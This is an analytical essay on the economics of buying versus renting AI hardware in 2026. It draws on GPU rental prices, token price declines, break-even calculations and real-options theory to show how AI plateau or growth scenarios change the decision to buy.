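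One such comparison comes from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, found that every chip in Ornn's data rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its price had fallen in a straight line to zero over six years. Old chips can easily stay above that line because it falls to a sixth of the starting price after five years. A chip whose rent had fallen by three quarters by then would still be 50% above it. Sternstein acknowledges that the A100 and H100 spent more time below the line than above it, and that the big rise in rents began only in April.

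Some rents fell in late November. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reports, citing a SemiAnalysis note, that SpaceX cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is now offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour per chip. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX's average rent was still rising. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports him saying that deployments of up to roughly 5,000 chips are getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters cost more. Musk has an interest in high rents because he owns the chips, but his account is consistent with SemiAnalysis's, which described cuts only for small customers. The $5 price for an H200 is still about two and a half times what the chip earned in early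 March.

### Why progress can raise or lower the rent

Better models make an hour of computing worth more, because the same chip can do more valuable work. Better chips make old ones worth less, because they do that work more cheaply. Suppose that an old chip completes *q* jobs an hour and a new one completes *Q*. If a job is worth *v* to the customer and the new chip rents for *R*, then, leaving aside differences in convenience,

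rent of the old chip ≤ q × (the smaller of v and R/Q)

Customers won't pay more for a job than it is worth to them, or more than the same job costs on a new chip. Suppose an old chip does 10 jobs an hour and a new one does 40. If the old chip costs $0.40 an hour to run, which is Zeoli's figure for the A100, its running cost is $0.04 per job.

| Situation | Value of a job | Rent of a new chip | Highest rent for the old chip |
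|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold out | $0.30 | $12 | $3 |
| Better model, chips still sold out | $0.60 | $24 | $6 |
| Better model, plenty of new chips | $0.60 | $4 | $1 |
| Plenty of chips that do 160 jobs an hour | $0.60 | $4 | $0.25 |

Better models raise the rents of old chips only while new chips are scarce. During a shortage, customers bid rents up to the value of the work, so a model that doubles that value doubles an old chip's rent. Once there are enough new chips, competition pulls their rent down towards what they cost to supply. If a job then costs $0.10 on a new chip, the owner of an old chip can charge no more than that, however valuable the job has become. When the next generation of chips arrives, the old chip's rent falls below its running cost and it is no longer worth running.

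The A100 is still well short of that point. Its rent has fallen by about 18% a year since 2020. At that rate, it would take about six more years to fall from $1.30 to $0.40, and most cloud companies would have retired the chip by then. If the rent halved every year, it would take less than two years.

New model designs can also help older chips. Mixture-of-experts models read few of their parameters for each token, which suits a cheap chip with a lot of memory. At 1 September rental prices, Ornn calculated that an A100 in constant use could produce a million tokens of gpt-oss-120B for $0.12, compared with $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200. On an older dense model, the A100 did not have this advantage. The A100 and H100 results for gpt-oss-120B come from different set-ups, so the exact ratio is doubtful.

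Models that outgrow a chip's memory have the opposite effect. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80. In late November it rented for $6.53, more than twice the price of completed H100 rentals in October. The prices come from different dates and possibly different indexes, but a gap this large suggests that customers were paying a large premium for the extra memory.

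### Progress or shortage

Rising rents therefore can't be read as a measure of AI progress. SemiAnalysis describes several causes of the rise in early 2026. Demand for Anthropic's coding agent had soared, and the company's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter. AI companies had also raised a great deal of money to spend on chips. Contract prices for common kinds of memory were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators postponed new data centres as a result. The higher server prices and the delays would have pushed up rents for existing chips even if AI models had not improved.

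Tunguz attributes jumps in the B200's rental price to AI progress, because every major model release since September 2025 came just before a jump or coincided with one. This is weak evidence, because developers released major models so often in those months that almost any jump would have been close to a release.

Comparing prices with quantities helps distinguish a shortage from stronger demand. A shortage by itself raises the price and lowers the amount sold, while stronger demand raises both. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing about 2.5 times a year, so demand must have grown faster for rents to rise. Demand for the A100 must also have outgrown supply, because its rent went up while the number on offer rose by 13%. Better models probably account for much of that demand, but money raised from investors accounts for some of it, and the price doesn't show how much.

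The shortage hurts buyers of office computers. In early 2026, a16z's newsletter *Charts of the Week* linked a rise of about 25% in producer prices for computers to the cost of memory. An owner of data-centre chips can recover higher costs by charging higher rents, but an office pays more for the same machine.

The firm considering a DGX Spark would pay these raised prices. If memory becomes cheap again, the machine's resale value will probably fall, even if it remains as useful to the firm.

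A shortage of power has opposing effects on demand for older chips. Electricity is only about $0.05 of the A100's hourly running cost, so its price hardly matters, but a hall with power and cooling takes years to build. While new halls are delayed, customers have to keep using the chips in old ones. However, an A100 draws up to 400 watts and a B200 about 1,000, and at recent rents the B200 earns nearly three times as much per kilowatt. An owner whose hall is full therefore has a reason to replace chips that still make money, if new ones are available and the building can cool them.

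### What a plateau would do to old chips

Old chips would lose value fastest if models stopped improving while new chips kept getting better. Demand might still grow for a while as businesses found uses for existing models, but the value of an hour of computing would stop rising, and new chips would keep making that hour cheaper. Stephen Balaban, a co-founder of the chip-rental company Lambda, says that people who expected owners to throw chips away after five years have been wrong all along. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes him but doubts that chip owners deserve so much of the credit. In its view, the outcome depends on whether customers keep finding valuable uses for the chips, and it points to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as the uses that appeared in time for 2026.

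The owners have little protection against a fall in demand because their chips are so new. Zeoli calculates that when the number of installed chips grows by 50% a year, 61% of them are no more than two years old. Customers who needed fewer chips would mostly be giving up good ones. Straight-line depreciation would also take more of what the chips earn after running costs, 40% with no growth compared with 31% at 50% growth, even if accounting policy and breakdown rates stayed the same.

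If chips stopped improving instead, an old one would stay worth using for longer, because replacing it would bring less benefit. In the example above, the old chip would keep earning up to $1 an hour until it broke. But rents that a shortage has pushed up can still fall while chip progress is paused. From 2023 to mid-2024, the computing power a dollar bought hardly improved, yet the H100's short-term rent fell from more than $8 to $4.77 an hour, probably because supply was catching up with demand.

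The cuts of November 2026 could start another such fall. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that a lot of computing capacity is coming up for rent at once, and that restrictions on Chinese companies may free more of it. Prices could fall for these reasons without a plateau in AI progress, and AI models were still improving when SpaceX lowered its prices. Ornn's forward prices, which are analysts' estimates and not offers, already imply that in the fourth and fifth years of a new contract, an H200 will rent for about a third of its August price and an A100 for about three quarters. The A100's rent has less far to fall because the shortage never raised it very much. Somebody who pays 158% of the original price for a B200 is relying on the shortage to last.

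## What studies of owning and renting find

An office that doesn't rent out its machine saves only what it would otherwise have paid a provider. Published estimates of how long those savings take to cover the purchase price range from nine days to several decades. The studies' assumptions about how busy the machines are and which rented model they replace vary much more than the machines themselves.

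### The break-even rule

A machine breaks even when

purchase price − resale value = total over the years owned of (rental bill avoided − power − upkeep)

Suppose that a machine costs $3,500 to buy and $150 a year to run, and that it replaces a rental bill of $1,500 a year. If the bill would have stayed level, the machine saves $1,350 a year and pays for itself in 2.6 years. If the price of the same service halves every year, the savings soon disappear:

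| Year | Bill avoided | Saved after running costs | Still to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500 | $1,350 | $2,150 |
| 2 | $750 | $600 | $1,550 |
| 3 | $375 | $225 | $1,325 |
| 4 | $188 | $38 | $1,288 |

In the fifth year, renting would cost $94, less than running the machine, so the owner would save money by switching it off and renting. Without resale, the owner would never recover the purchase price. An owner who sold the machine after four years would need to get about $1,290, or 37% of the original price, to break even.

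If the rental bill halves every year, lower running costs wouldn't make this purchase pay for itself, because all the bills would add up to only twice the first year's, or $3,000. With running costs included and no resale, the machine pays for itself within five years only if the bill falls by less than about 29% a year.

The firm's use may also grow. If use doubles each year while the price halves, the bill stays at $1,500 and the machine again pays for itself in 2.6 years, provided it is fast enough to do four times the original work by the third year.

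### The rented model used for comparison

SkepticCTO's *Local AI Hardware*, a blog post from May 2026, also calculates a payback period of 2.6 years, using assumptions that deliberately favour the buyer. A $3,299 desktop with 128 GB of memory runs Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, and generates 120 tokens a second nonstop all year. Each token replaces one bought from DeepInfra, a cheap host that charges $0.34 per million output tokens for the same model, so the owner saves about $1,280 a year. Electricity, which the calculation leaves out, would cost $195 a year and lengthen the payback period to three years.

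AMD's *Agent Computers* estimates a payback period of about six months for one of the company's own desktop systems. AMD sells the hardware, but the payback is shorter mainly because the study compares the machine with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more expensive closed model. This brings the avoided bills to as much as $750 a month, seven times SkepticCTO's figure. The comparison is fair only if the local model does the firm's work as well as Sonnet 4.5 and nobody rents out a model of that quality for less.

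An academic cost study has the same weakness. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, compared nine open-weight models on owned hardware with five commercial models. The hardware took between 0.3 and 69.3 months to pay for itself. The shortest time was for running EXAONE 4.0 32B on a $2,000 gaming card instead of using Claude 4 Opus at $75 per million output tokens. Measured against GPT-5, the same card took 2.3 months. Pan and colleagues assumed that prices stay level and that the card is busy throughout working hours, and they left out staff and maintenance costs.

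Prices have fallen since then. In September 2026, OpenAI released a small model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026). At Luna's price, with everything else in Pan and colleagues' formula unchanged, the gaming card would take about five years to pay for itself, up from 2.3 months.

The quality the firm needs therefore determines both whether the machine can do the work and how large a bill it replaces. Suppose reviewing a contract takes 20,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, most of them reasoning. At September's prices, a thousand reviews cost $1,200 with GPT-6 Astra and $12 with Luna. A desktop machine can't replace Astra if the firm needs a model that good, but if Luna is good enough, the machine saves $12 per thousand reviews.

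Between those extremes, an office machine might run a model that is good enough for the firm's contracts when Luna isn't. Even then, the firm could rent the same open-weight model from a host. Ornn found that the cheapest adequate open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model cost, although closed models were cheaper at some quality levels. If the firm compares the machine only with closed models, it will attribute savings to the machine that it could also get by renting.

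### Hours of use and batching

SkepticCTO assumes that the machine runs constantly, but most offices don't use AI around the clock. Ramp, which manages corporate cards and expenses, can see when its customers use AI. Stevens (2026) reports in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that business use is steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends. A machine that is busy for a 40-hour working week runs 24% of the time, which lengthens SkepticCTO's payback from 2.6 years to nearly 11, before electricity. At 10% use, payback takes about 25 years. In *The Real Cost of Using AI in 2026*, adlrocha, a light user who uses models for about 90 hours a month, or 12% of the time, calculates that a €2,900 machine would take decades to pay back.

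Pan and colleagues recommend small models to businesses that need fewer than 10 million tokens a month. But they calculated the payback of 2.3 months for about 127 million tokens a month, the most the card can produce. A business that used 10 million would take about 29 months to break even, even at GPT-5's 2025 price.

SkepticCTO's machine also has to process five to eight requests at once, in a batch, to reach 120 tokens a second. A provider with thousands of customers can keep its batches full, but an office of ten people often has only one or two requests running.

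Ornn estimates that a firm renting data-centre chips to run an open-weight model pays $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, but only if the chips work through a queue without a break. In Ornn's base case, which is closer to serving people who are waiting for answers, gpt-oss-120B costs $0.29 to $0.98. DeepInfra charges $0.34 for a somewhat smaller model, which is near the bottom of that range. A firm that runs its own model on rented chips can easily pay more than a host would charge, and Ornn's figures cover only the chips and leave out the staff who look after them.

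### Labour and waiting

Few of the published calculations include labour, which can outweigh everything else. SkepticCTO warns that driver problems and software updates can take hours every month. If an employee whose time costs $50 an hour spends two hours a month on the machine in the example above, labour adds $1,200 a year. The annual saving falls from $1,350 to $150, and the payback period rises from 2.6 years to 23.

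Haldar, in *The case against local LLMs*, expects this burden to keep most people renting, just as factories gave up their own generators once they could buy electricity from the grid. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence Per Watt*, instead draw on the move from mainframes to personal computers as computing became more energy-efficient. Neither analogy settles much. Personal computers did become easy enough for an office to run without a specialist, and local models may too, but the firm has to budget for the software as it is now.

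Slow answers also waste working time. *AI bill shock* (Allen, 2026), a note from the consultancy Analysys Mason, gives no break-even figure but points out that employees who wait for a slow machine juggle two tasks and get less done. If each of ten employees lost five minutes a week this way, at $50 an hour and 48 working weeks a year, the firm would lose $2,000 a year, more than the whole rental bill in the example.

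### How fast the price of the same quality falls

The best recent evidence on prices is in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). The paper uses weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. With a model's capability, speed and some other features held fixed, the price per token fell by 71% a year, or by a factor of about 3.4.

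That is slower than the factor of 5 to 10 a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for the best-value models. But when they included all models, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two, which brings the two estimates fairly close.

How fast prices fall also depends on how difficult the work is. On graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. Even at the slower rate, the machine in the example would not save enough to cover its price. Its savings would total about $2,640 over five years, after which it would cost more to run than to replace.

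A customer has to switch models to get most of these savings. Zhang and colleagues found that providers rarely change the price of a model already on sale, and that the prices of existing models, weighted by use, rose about 11% a year. Prices fall overall mainly because new models offer more for the money. A firm that never switched might therefore see something like the level bill in the example. That bill would be a poor standard for judging a machine, though, because switching models is usually much less trouble than installing a machine.

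There are exceptions. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $6 per million output tokens and cut its price to $1.20 five weeks later. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.50, so the output price of OpenAI's small model fell to a twelfth of its June level in three months. More expensive models have become cheaper too. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半*, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October at half the price of its predecessor and said that it completed tasks in one professional test for about a third of the cost.

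When prices fall because of a smaller open-weight model that is just as good, an owner can run that model too and finish the same work in less time. A busy machine can then do more work, so the value of its total output falls less than the price. The smaller model doesn't improve the finances of a machine that is already idle most of the day.

### Whether total bills fall

Businesses have responded to cheaper tokens mostly by buying better models and more output. The price per token at fixed quality fell by 71% a year, but the average price paid by buyers in Zhang and colleagues' study fell by only 17%. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, yet spending had doubled since late 2025. Ramp's customers' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*,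 and Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months.

Business spending on tokens then stayed flat for two months while the number of tokens used rose, Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication*. By October, Ramp's price index had fallen 48% from its February peak. Part of that fall comes from customers choosing cheaper models and from agents rereading stored text at a discount, so it overstates how much cheaper any particular task became. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes companies that now make a cheaper model the default for all employees.

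Estimates of how fast spending grew in the autumn differ. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, puts the growth in spending by Ramp's customers at 1.65% in October. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives 40% for the same month and 8% for November, apparently for a different group of buyers. It also reports that token use rose 79% in November while the average price fell 39%. Both sources show use growing much faster than spending.

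A level bill would seem to favour buying, but only if the machine can handle the usage that keeps the bill level. A machine with spare hours can supply twice as many tokens from a small model, but it can't replace Fable or Astra if employees have moved to those. By Kharazian's figures, four frontier model families accounted for 69.5% of spending in October.

Kharazian also reports that the median firm spends $16.32 per employee a month on AI, compared with $10,200 in the top 1%. For a firm with ten employees, the median is about $1,960 a year. If that spending is split between frontier and cheaper models as it is across all Ramp's customers, about $600 of it goes to models that an office machine might replace. At that rate, a $4,999 DGX Spark would take more than eight years to pay for itself, even if electricity were free and prices stayed the same.

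### Price rises

Providers may not keep cutting prices. Zhang and colleagues found that developers raised the low launch prices of two heavily used models once customers had settled in: Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026. Company bills have also risen because usage-based pricing has replaced fixed licences, according to Daly (2026) in *Why AI Spending Is Soaring*. Heavy users on flat subscriptions had been getting a large discount.

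Costs are rising as well. Chip rents went up in November while token prices fell, and Phillips (2026) argues in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the industry's costs already exceed what it can charge and that the gap is widening. Allen also said in July that providers were losing money. But Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to 吕's account of its share-sale filing. OpenAI reportedly expects to use up as much as $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030, so its present prices may depend partly on investors' willingness to keep funding it.

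If OpenAI and Anthropic raised prices sharply, customers could move to open-weight models. Ornn counted 18 to 22 hosts for several popular open-weight models, and competition among hosts should keep prices near the cost of running the models. That cost can rise when chips are scarce, but hosts spread it across many customers who share the chips.

Hardware prices have already risen. In May, SkepticCTO found a version of the DGX Spark with 128 GB of memory for $3,494. The 64 GB version now starts at $4,999. If the 64 GB machine saved the same $1,280 a year, it would take 3.9 years to pay for itself instead of 2.7, again assuming that it runs day and night and that electricity is free. Token prices would have to rise a lot and stay high to offset the higher hardware price.

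### Reasons to own other than cost

SkepticCTO concludes that cost is irrelevant if data cannot leave the firm's network. Medical privacy law, rules on where personal data may be stored, or a duty to keep clients' documents confidential put some firms in that position. Others could satisfy their clients with a strict contract or a rented server that they don't share with other customers. The firm with the contracts should find out which applies, because a machine in the office protects data only if somebody installs security updates and controls who can access it.

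The break-even rule can put a price on this benefit. When rental prices halve every year, the machine in the example is about $1,290 short of breaking even after four years, or roughly $320 a year. A law firm might gladly pay that to keep its clients' papers in the building, but the expense would be harder to justify if upkeep also took two hours of an employee's time every month.

A local model also works without an internet connection. Defence contractors and some financial institutions isolate their networks, and other firms may want a model on a ship, at a remote site or during a provider's outage. For an ordinary office with a reliable connection, a small model on an existing laptop may be enough backup.

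Owners can also decide when their model changes. Zhang and colleagues found that developers announced the retirement of a model after a median of 11 months and stopped serving it after 16. A firm that had tested a closed model on 200 old contracts would then have to test its replacement. A firm that owns its hardware can keep the exact open-weight model it tested for as long as it likes. Renting an open-weight model gives a firm much of the same control, since it can change hosts if one drops the model. However, the new host may compress the parameters differently, which can change the answers.

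Finally, owning a machine limits spending. On a rented service, agents can start other agents and run up large bills before anyone notices, and Allen points out that the services he studied had no hard cut-off like the one on a prepaid phone. An owned machine costs no more than its purchase price, power and upkeep, but Allen adds that the useful work it can do is also limited.

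## How each trajectory changes the decision to buy

A firm can use the break-even rule to work out whether a machine would pay for itself, but not whether to buy now or in a year, when the machines on sale may be better and the firm may know more about where AI is heading. Scientists and economists worked out much of the theory for that choice before language models existed.

### Waiting for a faster computer

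A scientist with a big enough calculation can finish it sooner by going to the beach first, as Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) showed in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the speed a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months. Suppose a job would take *N* months on a machine bought today. Someone who waits *s* months gets a machine 2^(s/18) times as fast and finishes after

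finishing time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting delays the start but shortens the computing time. At first, each month of delay cuts the computing time by *N* × (ln 2)/18 months, or about *N*/26. This saves more than the month spent waiting only if *N* is above 26, so anyone with a shorter job should start at once. For a longer job, the best wait is 26 × ln(*N*/26) months, after which the new machine takes another 26 months, whatever the job's original length. With a 41-month job, the scientist should wait a year and will finish about three months sooner than by starting now.

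The calculation fails when prices rise faster than machines improve, because it assumes the same budget buys more speed each month. Office machines became more expensive in 2026. If the same money buys a slower machine next year, waiting delays the start of a job and also makes it take longer to run, so waiting isn't justified for a job of any length. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the calculation, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

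Even in a normal market, the threshold depends on which part of the machine limits the work. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, analysed the chips Nvidia released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Computing speed per dollar, at the 16-bit precision common in AI, rose by 40.8% a year, while memory per dollar rose by only 9.0% and memory bandwidth per dollar by 7.8%. At those rates, waiting makes sense for a job limited by computing speed only if the job would take more than about three years. For a job limited by bandwidth, as writing an answer for one user usually is, the threshold is more than 13 years. These figures are based on launch prices of data-centre chips, so they are only a rough guide to desktops, but they give an office little reason to wait.

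Better software can be a reason to wait, depending on the buyer. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argued that developers should not let a training run last more than 14 to 15 months, because a competitor who started later would have better chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI later lowered the limit to about 9 months, mostly because of algorithms, which it had improving threefold a year, compared with 1.35-fold for hardware. An office buying a general-purpose machine doesn't have to wait for better algorithms, because it can load better models later, but the buyer of a chip with one model built in may have reason to wait, because that model can't be replaced.

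Developers haven't followed the rule closely. *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run* tested the theory on 95 past runs and found that their chips were on average two and a half years old and gave about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. New chips arrive only every year or two, so a short delay often gains nothing. Chips also remain useful after a run ends, so a developer doesn't have to recover their whole cost from one model.

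Unlike the scientist, who gets nothing until the calculation is finished, an office saves money in every month it uses the machine, so it gives up those savings while it waits.

### Purchases that are hard to undo

A buyer who can't get the money back should often wait even when a purchase looks profitable. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now has an expected gain of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected gain is worth $386 today. Building now would beat waiting only if the chance of a price rise were above 88%, or if the factory cost less than $642.

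The extra $86 is the value of waiting, which lets the firm avoid a bad investment. McDonald and Siegel (1982) note in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that this value disappears when the buyer can always recover the cost. A firm that buys computers can recover only part of it. Pindyck points out that even new computers resell well below their purchase price, partly because a second-hand buyer can't tell a good one from a bad one.

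In the published version of their paper, McDonald and Siegel (1986) found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook made this way of thinking standard. The ratio of benefit to cost at which the firm should invest is

β / (β − 1), where β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

Here *r* is the interest rate, σ is how much the project's value fluctuates in a year, and δ is the income the firm gives up by waiting a year, as a share of the project's value. With *r* and δ at 4% and σ at 20%, β and the ratio are both 2.

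An office shouldn't apply that factor of two to a computer without checking δ. A machine that the firm needs for only four years loses about a quarter of its benefit with each year of delay. If δ is 25%, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.09, and the firm should buy almost as soon as the purchase is profitable. If the value of the machine is also very uncertain, with σ at 60%, the ratio goes back up to about 1.8. (The formula assumes an opportunity that never expires, so these figures show the direction better than the size.)

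Another reason to wait is that a better product may soon appear. *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) models a firm that expects a series of improvements but doesn't know when they will come. The firm should buy the best available technology once its own equipment has fallen far enough behind. If a long time passes without an advance, a technology the firm had earlier turned down may also become worth buying, because the firm now expects less from waiting. News of a coming advance can delay purchases of what is already on sale, according to *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of this research. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) presents evidence that real buyers behave this way.

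The loss from buying early depends on the share of later progress that the system can still benefit from after purchase. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, calls this share ρ, so a system that captures half of all later improvement has a ρ of 0.5. If we ignore what a firm learns from using the system, faster progress favours waiting when the probability that a later purchase would pay off is higher than ρ. This share is close to zero for Taalas's HC1 but can be high for a general machine.

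Tewari compares buying and waiting with a pilot, a small trial that commits the firm to little. In one of his examples, the pilot is best when ρ is 0.2 and full deployment is best when ρ is 0.8, even though expected progress is the same. Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI, and he chose the numbers to illustrate the model. The model assumes that the benefit of owning a system grows as AI improves. For a firm that buys a machine to avoid a rental bill, the benefit can shrink instead, because progress makes the bill smaller.

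### A purchase with two outcomes

Suppose a firm needs AI models close to the frontier for the next four years, and a $4,000 machine would save it $2,000 a year in rent. If AI reaches a plateau now, the machine stays good enough for all four years and the firm gains $8,000 − $4,000 = $4,000. If growth continues, the machine is good enough for only one year. The firm saves $2,000 in rent, sells the machine for $1,000, and loses $1,000 overall. These figures exclude interest.

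If *q* is the chance of a plateau, the expected gain from buying now is

4,000q − 1,000(1 − q) = 5,000q − 1,000

That is positive when *q*, the chance of a plateau, is above only 20%, which would justify buying for a firm that had to choose today between buying and never buying.

But the firm can rent for a year and then decide. If growth continues, it keeps renting and loses nothing. If progress plateaus, it buys the machine with three years left and gains $6,000 − $4,000 = $2,000. Waiting is therefore worth $2,000*q*, and buying now is better only if *q* is above one third. If the machine will cost $1,000 more next year, waiting is worth only $1,000*q*, and the threshold falls to one quarter.

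| Chance of a plateau | Buy now | Rent for a year, then decide | Rent for a year, machine then costs $1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$500 | $200 | $100 |
| 20% | $0 | $400 | $200 |
| 25% | $250 | $500 | $250 |
| 33% | $667 | $667 | $333 |
| 50% | $1,500 | $1,000 | $500 |

The same reasoning gives a general rule for when to wait. Provided that buying now is profitable at all, the firm should buy now if

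q × (savings missed by waiting + price rise) > (1 − q) × loss avoided by waiting

By waiting, the firm in the example misses $2,000 of savings if progress plateaus and avoids a $1,000 loss if growth continues. An expected price fall counts as a negative price rise. If the machine will be $1,000 cheaper next year, the threshold rises to 50%.

Rising prices can remove the value of waiting, but however fast they rise, the firm still needs a 20% chance of a plateau to justify buying. *Should You Build a Local AI PC Now or Wait?* (Stewart, 2026), an April buyer's guide, told most readers to buy at once because prices would not fall. It was right that memory was expensive, as a 32 GB kit had gone from about $80 to $432 in a year. But it compares buying now only with buying later, and leaves out whether to buy at all. It also treats the experience a buyer misses by waiting as a reason to buy now,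 though a firm can get much of that experience by renting the same open-weight models. The guide's website may earn commission on purchases, and the guide says a 24 GB card can run a 70-billion-parameter model that would need about 38 GB at 4 bits.

Waiting is worth less than in the example if a year of renting doesn't reliably reveal the trend. It may not, because an S-curve can look exponential until shortly before it flattens. If the evidence after a year is right only 80% of the time, and the firm buys when it points to a plateau, waiting is worth 1,800q − 200 and the threshold for buying now drops from 33% to 25%.

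The threshold for buying now also depends on the four-year limit. If the firm kept replacing the machine every four years during a plateau, a year's delay would cost it only an average year's gain, or $1,000, and the threshold would be 50%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the firm saves $2,000 every year during a plateau, which requires rental prices to level off along with capability. Models could stop improving while chips kept getting cheaper, and competition would then lead providers to pass much of that saving on to renters. If a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year and rental prices fall in step, the machine saves $2,000 in the first year, then $1,342, $901 and $605. The gain over four years shrinks from $4,000 to about $850, and a plateau must be at least 54% likely for buying now to beat even never buying.

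### Four kinds of buyer

The two-outcome example describes a buyer who needs to stay near the frontier. Other buyers face different risks, and some would benefit from a different trajectory. In the table, "steady growth" means recent trends continue, and "faster growth" means AI speeds up its own development.

| Buyer | Faster growth | Steady growth | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has one fixed task | Rent, or use a computer already in the office | Rent, unless the data must stay in the building | Buy if the machine will be busy and rental prices have settled |
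| Needs the frontier | Rent | Rent | Keep renting until models that fit on a machine catch up |
| Rents out chips | Buy only while chips are scarce and customers will sign long contracts | Buy if contracts cover most of the cost | Avoid new purchases |
| Wants a device with a built-in model | Buy only if it pays for itself in months | Buy for a task that won't change | Strongest case for buying |

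For a firm with a fixed task, such as sorting mail into ten categories, the risk of buying is that somebody else will do the same job for almost nothing. If the price of the same quality falls by 71% a year, as Zhang and colleagues found, the $4,000 machine saves about $2,800 over four years, and the firm loses $1,200 before any resale. If faster growth made the price fall tenfold a year, the savings would be about $2,200. The machine would still do its job well in both cases. A smaller model might also do the job on a computer the firm already has.

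For a firm whose documents can't leave the building, fast progress is a reason to buy early, contrary to the usual advice, provided that developers keep releasing good models that fit on the machine. The firm gets most of the benefit of progress after the purchase, when it runs better models on the same hardware. It has no rental bill to compare with, so it has to weigh the machine's price against the value of the work. Suppose that the work is worth $1,000 in the first year. If models never improve, a $4,000 machine just breaks even over four years. If better models raise the value of its work by half each year, the total is about $8,100 and the firm gains $4,100. By waiting a year, the firm would lose the first $1,000 and save only about $330, since the same amount of memory gets about 8% cheaper in a year at the rate found by Del Sozzo and colleagues.

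For someone who needs a frontier model, only a plateau favours buying hardware, and even then not immediately. The best model that runs on a gaming card has recently trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If money for larger training runs ran out but algorithms kept improving, the frontier could stall and small models could catch up in about that time, at least on reasoning. If the plateau came from a lack of new ideas, small models might stop improving too. The gap would then remain, and renting would remain the better choice.

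Owners who rent out chips can be worst off in the plateau that makes an office machine safest. Take Zeoli's $40,000 H100 again, with the same use and running costs. If rent starts at October's $2.74, three paths show the difference:

- If scarcity keeps the rent at $2.74, the owner recovers the cost in 2.8 years.
- If it falls by 18% a year, as the A100's has since 2020, recovery takes about 3.8 years.
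- If the value of the work stops rising while new chips make computing a third cheaper each year, the rent falls below the running cost in the sixth year. By then the owner has recovered only about $32,000.

Faster AI progress doesn't guarantee the first path, since many better chips may arrive along with it. But the expectation that AI will soon level off is a bad reason for this buyer to buy hardware.

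The buyer of a device with a built-in model has to be sure of the task and of how long the device will take to recover its cost. During a plateau, the device keeps its advantage in speed and energy, and no better model appears to replace it. While progress continues, the owner is relying on the job to stay the same. A buyer who expects to replace the device should count only the savings it will produce before then.

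The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) argued that replacing a computer every two years had stopped making sense once easy gains in speed ended. That slowdown was in chips, and a plateau in AI models need not have the same effect on how long people keep hardware.

### Hedges

Renting first is the cheapest protection for most offices. The firm can test a rented model on its old contracts and record how many hours a day people use it. Tewari finds that a pilot beats waiting only if what the firm learns raises the expected value of its later decision by more than the pilot costs. A set of 200 contracts with known problems is easily worth its cost by that standard, because the firm can reuse it on every later model, but a demonstration built around one model's quirks may not be.

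A short lease seems to offer the savings of a machine without the risk of being stuck with it, but somebody has to bear that risk. In the two-outcome example, the machine loses $3,000 of its value in the first year if growth continues. Suppose that it loses $1,000 if a plateau arrives. A leasing company with the same expectations as the firm must charge at least

1,000q + 3,000(1 − q) = 3,000 − 2,000q

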